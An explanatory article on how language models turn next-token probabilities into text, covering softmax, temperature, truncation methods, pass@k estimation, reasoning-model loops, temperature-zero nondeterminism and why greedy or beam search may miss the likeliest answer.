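# Sampling From Foundation Models and What a Single Output Shows

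## How a language model turns probabilities into text

A language model is a computer system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is a likely next word and "wasn't" an unlikely one. The model can write text by picking a next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude generally build their replies this way, so the reply a user sees is one result of a random process and might have been different on another run.

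Jurafsky and Martin trace the idea of generating text from word probabilities to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1948 and the psychologists George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge in 1950. The simplest language models predict the next word from the previous word or handful of words, while current ones can use tens or hundreds of thousands of words.

These large language models are one kind of *foundation model*. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The later Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its training data contained more than 15 trillion tokens.

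### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, often with a space attached. Other languages break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, including three in the word "Trägheit" (inertia). The full list of tokens available to a model is its vocabulary, which can have a hundred thousand entries or more.

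For each position in a text, the network condenses everything before that position into a long list of numbers. A final layer then converts the list into one raw score per vocabulary token, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out in its account of the mechanism. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative and they do not add up to anything in particular, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

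pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one.

Suppose someone asks a model whether 3,599 is prime and wants a one-word reply. (It is not, since 59 × 61 = 3,599.) Suppose also that only three tokens have any real chance of coming next, with the invented logits below.

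| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.55 |
| No | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.33 |
| Perhaps | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.12 |

The exponentials sum to 13.52, and each row's probability is its exponential divided by that sum. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. A gap of 0.5 makes "Yes" about 1.65 times as probable as "No", whatever the other tokens' logits are. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in a real model the rest of the vocabulary would share a small remainder that this example leaves out.

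### The generation loop

Producing a reply takes many such predictions, one for each token:

1. The model reads the context, meaning the prompt and any part of the reply that already exists.
2. It computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits to probabilities.
3. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
4. The software appends that token to the context.
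5. The cycle repeats until the draw lands on a special stop token, or until the reply reaches a length limit that the operator has set.

The only random step is drawing each token. The rest is calculation, and in principle the same context always yields the same probabilities. The stop token is in the vocabulary and can be drawn like any other token, so the length of a reply also depends on chance. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length is usually determined during generation.

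Decoding is the procedure that turns next-token probabilities into text. The loop above is its simplest form, which draws each token using the model's unaltered probabilities. Most systems adjust the probabilities first, for instance by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Many image models and diffusion language models also sample their outputs, but they refine a whole image or passage over repeated steps instead of adding one token at a time.

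Drawing tokens singly might look like a makeshift for choosing a whole reply. For plain sampling the two amount to the same thing, and the reason is the chain rule of probability. Write x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T for the tokens of an output, the stop token included. Then

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁),

where the bar means "given" and every term also depends on the prompt. More compactly, the probability of the whole output is the product, over all positions t, of p(xₜ | earlier tokens). In the textbook's example the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "so long and thanks for", and then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place. The chance that the continuation begins "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

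To produce a particular output, the loop has to draw the first token, then the second given the first, and so on to the stop token. The probability of all those draws is exactly the product above, so the loop is as likely to return a given complete text as a single draw from the joint distribution (the list of all possible outputs with their probabilities). *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), states this equivalence and calls the method ancestral sampling. The equivalence holds only for unaltered probabilities and for outputs that reach the stop token before any length limit. If a setting changes the probabilities at each step, the loop draws from a different joint distribution.

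The probability of an exact reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is usually very small for a long reply. If a reply has 200 tokens and each had a 0.9 chance of being chosen given the tokens before it, the exact text had a chance of 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion. A second run will almost certainly differ in wording, but it may still reach the same conclusion, and for most purposes it is more useful to compare the conclusions.

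### Base models and post-training

The probabilities come from training, which usually has more than one stage. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token in the example had been "No", the penalty would have been −ln 0.33, or about 1.1; with a probability of 0.99, it would have been only about 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty. The average is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token follows such a context in the training text, so pretraining favors true statements only to the extent that the text reflects the truth.

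During pretraining, the model always predicts the next token from the true earlier text, even where its own prediction was poor. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice *teacher forcing*. During generation, the model instead predicts from the tokens it has already drawn, including any mistakes.

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It can answer questions because answers often follow questions in its training data. Given "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and the cue "A:", a good base model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin". But a question can also be followed by another question, as in an exam paper, so a base model may write more questions instead of an answer. In an earlier draft of their chapter on the subject, Jurafsky and Martin warn against expecting too much from a model trained only to predict the next word.

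Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner. Instruction tuning continues the same kind of training on requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, a judge, usually a person, marks the better response in each pair, and training pushes the model towards it. Developers may then apply reinforcement learning for reasoning, where the model tries problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward.

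None of this changes the loop. It changes the probabilities that the loop draws from, and for one common training objective there is an exact expression for the result. The objective is to earn high reward while staying close to the original model. Welleck and colleagues give the distribution that does this best:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y a whole output, p the original model and r the reward. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to p, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If β is 1 and one output earns one more point of reward than another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e, or about 2.7. Real training only approximates this result. Still, the formula shows that a base model and its post-trained version can give the same reply with very different frequencies, so a claim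 about what "the model" answers has to specify which version it is about.

### What one draw hides

Suppose the user who asked about 3,599 receives the reply "No". The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that "Yes" was more likely. A model that gave "No" a probability of 0.99 could also have produced it. Two users who asked the question separately would get different replies about 57 per cent of the time, since the chance that two draws agree is 0.55² + 0.33² + 0.12², or roughly 0.43. Ten draws would miss "Perhaps" in about 28 per cent of cases.

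What the single reply conceals is the answer distribution: how often each final answer would occur if someone sampled the same prompt many times under fixed settings. For one-word replies it is simply the column of probabilities in the table. For longer ones, the share of a given answer is the sum of the probabilities of every output that ends in it,

P(answer a | prompt) = sum of p(y | prompt) over all outputs y whose final answer is a.

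Thousands of differently worded replies may all conclude that 3,599 is composite. Each reply has a tiny probability, but together they can make that conclusion likely. There are too many possible outputs to list, so researchers estimate the distribution of conclusions by sampling replies and counting how often each conclusion appears. The estimate applies only to the prompt, model and decoding settings used.

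Where answers are right or wrong, a common summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In the prime-number example, p is 0.33, so a single draw gives the correct answer, "No", about a third of the time. The probability of getting at least one "No" in five draws is 0.87.

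In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems, using unit tests to check each attempt. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one sample each and 70.2 per cent with 100. Three example problems in the paper had single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, 100 attempts would make success almost certain on the first two and give about a 39 per cent chance of success on the third. A single failed attempt at the third problem would have wrongly suggested that Codex could not solve it.

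The formula applies to one problem at a time. With the average rate of 0.288 and k = 100, it would predict a solution to practically every problem, but Codex solved 70.2 per cent. The prediction is too high because success rates vary so much between problems. Extra samples add almost nothing on easy problems, and on some hard ones p is so close to zero that even a hundred tries usually fail. Readers can therefore infer little about the answer distribution for any one question from an average over many.

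Estimating pass@k needs some care, because p itself is unknown. Inserting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased result, as Chen and colleagues show. The curve flattens as p rises, so an unluckily low count drags the estimate down by more than an equally lucky one lifts it, and the estimate comes out too low on average. They instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one success:

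1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Both formulas assume separate draws from the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that break this assumption by taking n to be the number of test cases run on a single program, which measures something else. Asking a chatbot to "try again" in the same conversation also breaks the assumption, because the first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second.

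### Four meanings of "considered answer"

A single reply is only one draw from a model's distribution, and any more considered answer depends on the procedure used to produce it. Welleck and colleagues use the term *meta-generation* for procedures that call a model's ordinary sampling as one part of a larger program. In their example, the program prompts a model to prove a theorem by contradiction and by induction, draws five attempts at each, and then has the model pick the best of the ten. The model's parameters stay the same throughout, but the program has its own distribution over outputs, which may not resemble that of a single draw.

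At least four procedures could define a model's "considered answer". One is to take many samples and choose the most frequent answer. For 3,599 that answer is "Yes", which is wrong, and taking more samples would only confirm that it is the most frequent.

It could also be the answer the model gives after writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. If those steps include the product 59 × 61, the product becomes part of the context and "No" should become much more probable. The outcome is still random, because a different run may write different steps and reach a different answer.

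Another candidate is the answer chosen by search or a verifier, where a program generates several possibilities and a test, proof checker or trained model scores them. The result depends heavily on the scorer. Chen and colleagues report that a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7 per cent of problems with a single sample. Choosing the one of 100 samples with the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5 per cent, and choosing one that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5 per cent. However, it is hard to credit such an answer to the model, because the scorer may have supplied the knowledge needed to find it. If a coin marked "Yes" and "No" were tossed five times to answer whether a composite number is prime, and a program that tests for divisors chose among the results, the pair would give the correct "No" about 97 per cent of the time, although the program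 would do all the arithmetic.

Finally, the phrase could mean the answer that remains after critique. The model drafts a reply, it or another model writes objections, and the model revises the reply, repeating these steps until the reply stops changing or the rounds run out. The result depends on the critic as well as on the model, since an objection that points to divisors near 60 may change "Yes" to "No", while a bare "Are you sure?" might change a correct "No" to "Yes".

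For the same question and parameters, the most frequent answer can be "Yes" while reasoning and selection by a verifier both lead to "No", and critique can lead to either. Developers also combine these procedures, for example by taking the most frequent answer over many reasoned attempts, which may differ from the most frequent immediate answer. By definition, none of the four is the model's real answer. Later sections examine the evidence on how much they differ in practice.

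## Temperature, truncation and the first answer

Software that runs a language model usually adjusts the next-token probabilities before drawing from them, so the first answer a user sees depends on the settings as well as on the model. The most familiar setting is the temperature, a positive number T that divides every logit before softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(z_V / T)).

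With T equal to 1, nothing changes. A lower temperature widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the top tokens, while a higher one narrows the gaps and spreads the probability out. In the earlier example, a model that has to say whether 3,599 is prime gives "Yes", "No" and "Perhaps" logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. At temperature 0.5 these become 4, 3 and 1, whose exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7. At temperature 2 they become 1, 0.75 and 0.25, with exponentials of 2.72, 2.12 and 1.28. Dividing each exponential by the total for its temperature gives these probabilities:

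| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Perhaps | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Temperature changes the odds between tokens but keeps their ranking by probability the same. "Yes" is exp(0.5 / T) times as probable as "No", which is 2.7 times at temperature 0.5, 1.65 times at 1 and 1.28 times at 2. With the same model, a user has a 26 per cent chance of receiving the correct answer, "No", at temperature 0.5 and a 35 per cent chance at temperature 2.

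Dividing the logits by T is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) show in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* that this token-by-token operation only approximates the power distribution, which raises the probabilities of whole outputs to the same power and rescales them.

### Greedy decoding and truncation

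A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software treats the setting as a request for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The formula approaches greedy decoding as T shrinks: at temperature 0.1, "Yes" has a probability of 0.993. Greedy decoding would answer "Yes" to the prime-number question every time, so repeating the prompt would never reveal that "No" had a one-in-three chance at temperature 1.

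Truncation removes the least probable tokens and rescales the rest so that they sum to one again. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, describes the common methods:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p.
- Min-p sets a bar at a chosen fraction of the top token's probability and removes every token below it.

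Suppose a model has to continue "She poured herself a cup of", and only six tokens have any real chance of coming next. The first column of numbers gives invented probabilities, and the others show how each rule would change them.

| Next token | Unaltered | Greedy | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.40 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| coffee | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
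| water | 0.15 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| cocoa | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| soup | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| gravel | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p keeps four tokens here because the probabilities of the first three add up to only 0.85. The min-p threshold is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, so "soup" stays in and "gravel" drops out.

The rules differ most when one token has nearly all the probability or when many tokens share it evenly. If "tea" had a probability of 0.97, top-p and min-p would keep only "tea", while top-k would also keep two improbable tokens. If 100 tokens had a probability of 0.01 each, top-k would keep 3 of them, top-p 90 and min-p all 100.

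Operators often combine temperature with truncation, and the order of the two steps can matter. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so top-k keeps the same tokens in either order, but top-p may not. In the prime-number example with p = 0.85, "Yes" and "No" together reach 0.88 at temperature 1, so truncating first removes "Perhaps". Raising the temperature to 2 first lowers their total to 0.79, so "Perhaps" stays in. La Rosa notes that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, truncates first by default. In La Rosa's tests, swapping the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

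### Why top-p came about

Researchers were using top-k by 2018. Ari Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p in 2019, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, because choosing the most probable text worked badly. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that greedy decoding often produced degenerate, repetitive text, as did beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel.

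Plain sampling has the opposite weakness. The tail of the distribution contains tens of thousands of tokens, and although each is very improbable, a long text gives many chances to draw one. The model's probability estimates are also least reliable there. Top-p removes the tail but still samples randomly from the plausible tokens, and it keeps more tokens when more continuations are plausible. Holtzman and colleagues found that the resulting text came closer to human writing in both diversity and quality.

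### The dispute over min-p

Min-p is newer, and researchers disagree about how much it helps. Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2025 that it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. According to La Rosa, their evidence came from one small model, Mistral-7B, at temperatures of 1.5 to 3. Later that year, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the evidence, trying the same number of settings for every sampling method, and could not distinguish min-p's gains from those of the other methods. Equal tuning is reasonable because a method tried at more settings has more chances of a lucky high score.

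Neither result settles what truncation does at the temperatures people normally use, which La Rosa puts at roughly 0.6 to 1.0. La Rosa therefore ran thirteen open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Each model answered 50 GSM8K problems and 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, three times at each temperature. La Rosa also tested ten of the models with greedy decoding and six forms of truncation.

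Without truncation, six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. In the six, the share of outputs that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the number of completed wrong answers did not rise. La Rosa had another AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, label 152 outputs with the source model and temperature hidden. It labeled every Llama-3.1-8B output in the sample that hit the limit as degenerate text at temperature 1.3 and as coherent but unfinished at 0.7.

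Vocabulary size helps explain how such a small change in temperature can make output incoherent. Suppose one sensible token has a logit of 20 and 100,000 nonsensical ones have a logit of 0. At temperature 1, the nonsensical tokens share a probability of about 0.02 per cent at each step, so about 8 per cent of 400-token answers would contain at least one. At temperature 1.3, their share is 2 per cent, and a typical 400-token answer would contain eight. Each stray token joins the context and may make more nonsense likely. Longer answers have more chances to go wrong this way, which fits La Rosa's finding that only two models' scores fell sharply on GSM8K, where answers were about half as long as on MMLU-Pro.

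Fragility also depends on post-training. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, but Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38.

On the models that held their accuracy, no form of truncation clearly beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but with so few questions per test, La Rosa could rule out only gains above 9 points. On the fragile models at 1.3, every form of truncation helped, and the best one always brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. So min-p raises accuracy at high temperatures, as Nguyen and colleagues claimed, but other truncation methods do too, and at ordinary settings most models had little lost accuracy to recover. La Rosa tested only fairly small models on questions with checkable answers. The designers of truncation methods mainly wanted to keep open-ended writing coherent, which La Rosa did not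 measure.

### How success changes with temperature

An average over many questions can hide opposite effects on individual ones. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured each question separately. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH-500 (mathematics) and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what characters believe about one another's beliefs). For each model and question, they used 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2. They typically drew 1,500 samples at each temperature and graded them with a program.

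When they plotted a question's success rate against temperature, the curve nearly always had a single peak. At temperature zero the model gives the same output each time, apart from hardware effects, so the success rate is either 0 or 1. At very high temperatures the output approaches random tokens, and the success rate falls towards zero. A curve with a single peak must therefore either start at 1 and decline, or start at 0, rise to a maximum at the best temperature and then decline.

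The prime-number question has the second shape. The probability of "No" is 0 at temperature zero, 0.08 at 0.2, 0.26 at 0.5, 0.33 at 1 and 0.35 at 2. With a real vocabulary, it would fall towards zero at higher temperatures, as thousands of irrelevant tokens took up the probability.

The model got some questions wrong at temperature zero, but its accuracy on them peaked just above it. Orly and colleagues found that these are typically easy questions, which the model answers correctly at a high rate once there is a little randomness. This can happen with a long answer if the greedy path contains several near-ties. Suppose the greedy path leads to a mistake, and at each of five points along it the chosen token has a probability of 0.51 while the alternative, at 0.49, leads to the correct answer. Greedy decoding would fail every time. At temperature 0.1, the alternative has about a 40 per cent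 chance at each point, and the model would leave the wrong path at least once in about 92 per cent of attempts. A single greedy answer can therefore make a question look impossible for a model that would usually get it right.

The same data are relevant to choosing a temperature when a user can take several attempts. Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, at the best temperature for that question. A question with a success rate of 0.33 per attempt has a hardness of about 2.5. They call a temperature efficient for a question if it gives at least half the question's best success rate. Harder questions have narrower ranges of efficient temperatures, and fewer of them share an efficient temperature, but both effects grow only with the logarithm of hardness.

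For this reason, mixing temperatures helps less than one might expect. The best possible mix beat any single fixed temperature by about 10 per cent for at least some numbers of attempts. Much of that advantage disappeared when Orly and colleagues let the single temperature vary with the number of attempts.

The best temperature generally rises with the number of attempts, as Papagiannis and colleagues also found with a small Qwen programming model. Two invented questions illustrate why. At a low temperature, the model solves the first question 90 per cent of the time and the second 0.1 per cent. At a higher temperature, the rates are 60 and 5 per cent. With one attempt at each question, the low temperature is better, with an average success rate of 45 per cent against 33. With 100 attempts at each, the low temperature almost certainly solves the first question but has only a 10 per cent chance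 of solving the second, while the higher temperature almost certainly solves both. The best temperature for a first answer can therefore be a poor choice for finding out what a model can solve.

### Loops in reasoning models

Greedy decoding is a particular problem for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer and can get stuck repeating themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

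Every model looped at low temperatures, and did so less often as the temperature rose. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 per cent of its responses, while a version with 32 billion looped in 37 per cent. Models usually looped more on harder problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of its responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13 per cent of its responses to the easiest third.

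In one problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to find the probability that the last of six two-letter words contains the letter G. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then spent the rest of the response restating that each word is a sorted pair of letters. On another problem, it repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again.

Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops to imperfect learning. Developers trained OpenThinker3-1.5B on the outputs of a larger model, QwQ-32B. The larger model looped in 4 per cent of its responses and the smaller one in 30 per cent. If the smaller model had copied the larger one's probabilities exactly, the two rates should have been the same.

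A simplified task shows how an error in learning can become a loop. The researchers trained small models on walks through a network in which five paths lead away from a central point and only one reaches the goal. In the training examples, the walker at the center takes the correct path with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn, but the correct path changes from one example to the next. A model that can't identify it does best by splitting the 0.7 evenly, giving each path 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding chooses it every time.

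Sampling gets such a model out of the loop, but it doesn't correct the probabilities. At temperature 1, the model in this example would still choose the correct path only 14 per cent of the time, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. In their tests on real models, high temperatures removed most loops, but the smaller OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer responses than the model they had learned from. Each time a model repeats a passage, it also becomes more likely to continue it.

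Heavy compression makes loops more common. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Qwen3 that store each parameter in 2 bits instead of the usual 16. The compressed 32-billion-parameter model looped in 28.8 per cent of outputs with greedy decoding and 18 per cent at temperature 0.6, while its accuracy rose from 60.6 to 65 per cent. The higher temperature hardly helped the compressed 8-billion-parameter model, which looped in over 90 per cent of outputs at both settings and answered about one question in six correctly. These rates are weak evidence of how often the same models loop at full precision.

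Developers of reasoning models usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid repetitive loops (Arthur, 2026, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*). For these models, temperature zero does not reliably give the best or most careful answer.

### Why temperature zero may not repeat an answer

Greedy decoding often produces different replies to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. The differences start with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so they round the result of each addition. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. This rounding means the order of the additions can change the total.

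*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example of how the order of floating-point operations can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the company's researchers added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders, they got 102 different totals.

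The computations that produce a language model's reply normally add numbers in a fixed order, even though the cores of a graphics chip work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that many engineers were mostly wrong to blame the cores' unpredictable finishing order when a model gave different replies to the same prompt.

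The order does change with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. To keep all the cores busy, the software may split a long sum into pieces when the batch is small and leave it whole when the batch is large. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Even if the server is perfectly predictable, a user cannot see or control the other requests.

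The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens nearly tie. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may diverge because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

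Thinking Machines Lab tested a remedy by rewriting the basic operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It then ran the same prompt through Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a later summary of the work, 1,000 runs with standard software produced 80 different replies, while 1,000 runs with the rewritten operations produced identical replies.

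Repeatability costs speed. Thinking Machines Lab reported a slowdown of 61.5 per cent, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average of 34.35 per cent for a later version built into SGLang, a program for serving models. (Other ways of changing how a server computes its replies are harmless in this respect: speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model checks them, speeds up sampling without changing the distribution.)

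### What a repeatable answer leaves out

Thinking Machines Lab treats the variation at temperature zero as a fault to fix. Joshi and colleagues argue against determinism in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They say a language model represents a distribution of outputs, which a single fixed reply conceals. In their experiments, tests that took one greedy output per prompt underestimated how often rare but dangerous replies occur, and missed failures that appeared when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled many times.

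They separate three kinds of stability. A system has bitwise determinism if it returns an identical output every time. It has distributional reproducibility if individual outputs vary but each kind of output keeps the same frequency. It has semantic stability if the meaning or task result stays the same even when the wording changes. They consider the second and third better goals than the first. Earlier studies they cite found that final answers were often much steadier than wording, although accuracy in repeated runs at temperature zero could still differ by ten percentage points or more.

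Their main point is a reason not to rely on one greedy output, which would hide the chance of "No" in the prime-number example, but it is a weak reason to avoid making the arithmetic consistent. LMSYS's version of SGLang lets a user attach a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, to a request at any temperature. A researcher can send the same prompt with 1,000 different seeds, get varied replies, and later reproduce each one. The variation then comes from the model's probabilities and not from how busy the server was.

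### What users can still set

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can choose the temperature, the truncation method and often the seed. Many keep the defaults, which vary. When La Rosa checked in July 2026, the default temperature was 0.6 in the settings file for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.8 in llama.cpp. It was 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reference pages for the APIs that let other software send requests to their models. Mistral recommended 0.15 for its instruction-tuned models. Two people who question the same model without changing the settings may therefore be sampling from noticeably different distributions.

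Anthropic has gradually restricted which sampling settings users can change in its Claude models. Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025 state that users of Claude Opus 4.1 can set temperature or top-p but not both. For Claude Opus 4.7, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as no longer supported and ignores any values users send. In the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer who had worked through Anthropic's migration guide reported that any non-default value now returns an error. Replying to the bug report *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, staff at the code editor Cursor confirmed that the model no longer accepts a temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same restriction for Claude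 Sonnet 5.

Newer Claude models offer a different kind of control. The main setting in Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* is "effort", which sets how much the model reasons before it answers and does not change how it samples each token.

If a researcher requests temperature zero for Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter, the setting is ignored without an error message and the replies are drawn at the default setting. The researcher may then mistake the differences between replies for rounding effects. Repeated sampling from such a model still shows the answer distribution at the provider's settings, but the user cannot check how it would change at another temperature.

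## Why the likeliest next token need not lead to the likeliest answer

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but it often doesn't produce the most probable reply. The most probable reply, in turn, may not give the most probable answer. Both can happen in a toy model that answers a yes-or-no question with two tokens and can produce only four outputs.

| Output | Chance of first token | Chance of second token, given the first | Chance of output | Meaning |
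|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | yes |
| ba | 0.60 | 1/3 | 0.20 | no |
| bb | 0.60 | 1/3 | 0.20 | no |
| bc | 0.60 | 1/3 | 0.20 | no |

The likeliest first token is b, because the three outputs that begin with it have a combined probability of 0.60. Greedy decoding therefore starts with b and produces an output with a probability of 0.20. It can never produce the likeliest output, ab, which has a probability of 0.40. The likeliest answer is "no", because all three outputs that begin with b are wordings of it, although each is less probable than ab.

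Greedy decoding gives the most likely answer in this case only because every output that begins with b means the same thing. If ba meant "no", bb "perhaps" and bc "it depends", the most likely answer would be "yes", with probability 0.40, and greedy decoding would not produce it.

### Beam search and the empty translation

Finding the most likely output by checking every possibility is impossible for a real model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ outputs of ten tokens. Beam search is a compromise that follows several partial outputs at once. At each step it extends all of them by every possible next token, then keeps the most probable results, up to a fixed number called the beam width. A width of 1 is greedy decoding. With a width of 2, the search keeps both a and b after the first step of the example, then finds ab because its probability of 0.40 is higher than the 0.20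 of each of the other three outputs.

Beam search became the standard method in machine translation, but a more thorough search could make translations worse. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported in 2017 that quality fell once the beam grew too wide. In 2019 Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used an exact search to find the most probable output of a neural translation system, and for more than half of the sentences that output was an empty translation.

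This can happen because, by the chain rule, an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model gives the stop token a probability of 0.0001 at the start of a translation, and gives each token of a good 30-token translation a probability of 0.7. The good translation then has a probability of 0.7³⁰, or about 0.00002. The empty translation is the likeliest output, yet the model would draw it only about once in 10,000 samples. The rest of the probability is spread over a huge number of longer translations, many of them good and each very improbable. Narrow beam searches worked well partly because they failed to find the likeliest output.

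### Raising whole outputs to a power

A gentler way to favor probable outputs is to make them more frequent without always choosing the top one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed doing this with the power distribution. It raises the probability of each whole output y to a power α and rescales:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / (sum of p(y′)^α over all outputs y′).

When α is 1, the probabilities don't change. As α grows, probability shifts towards the most likely outputs, and in the limit only the most likely one remains.

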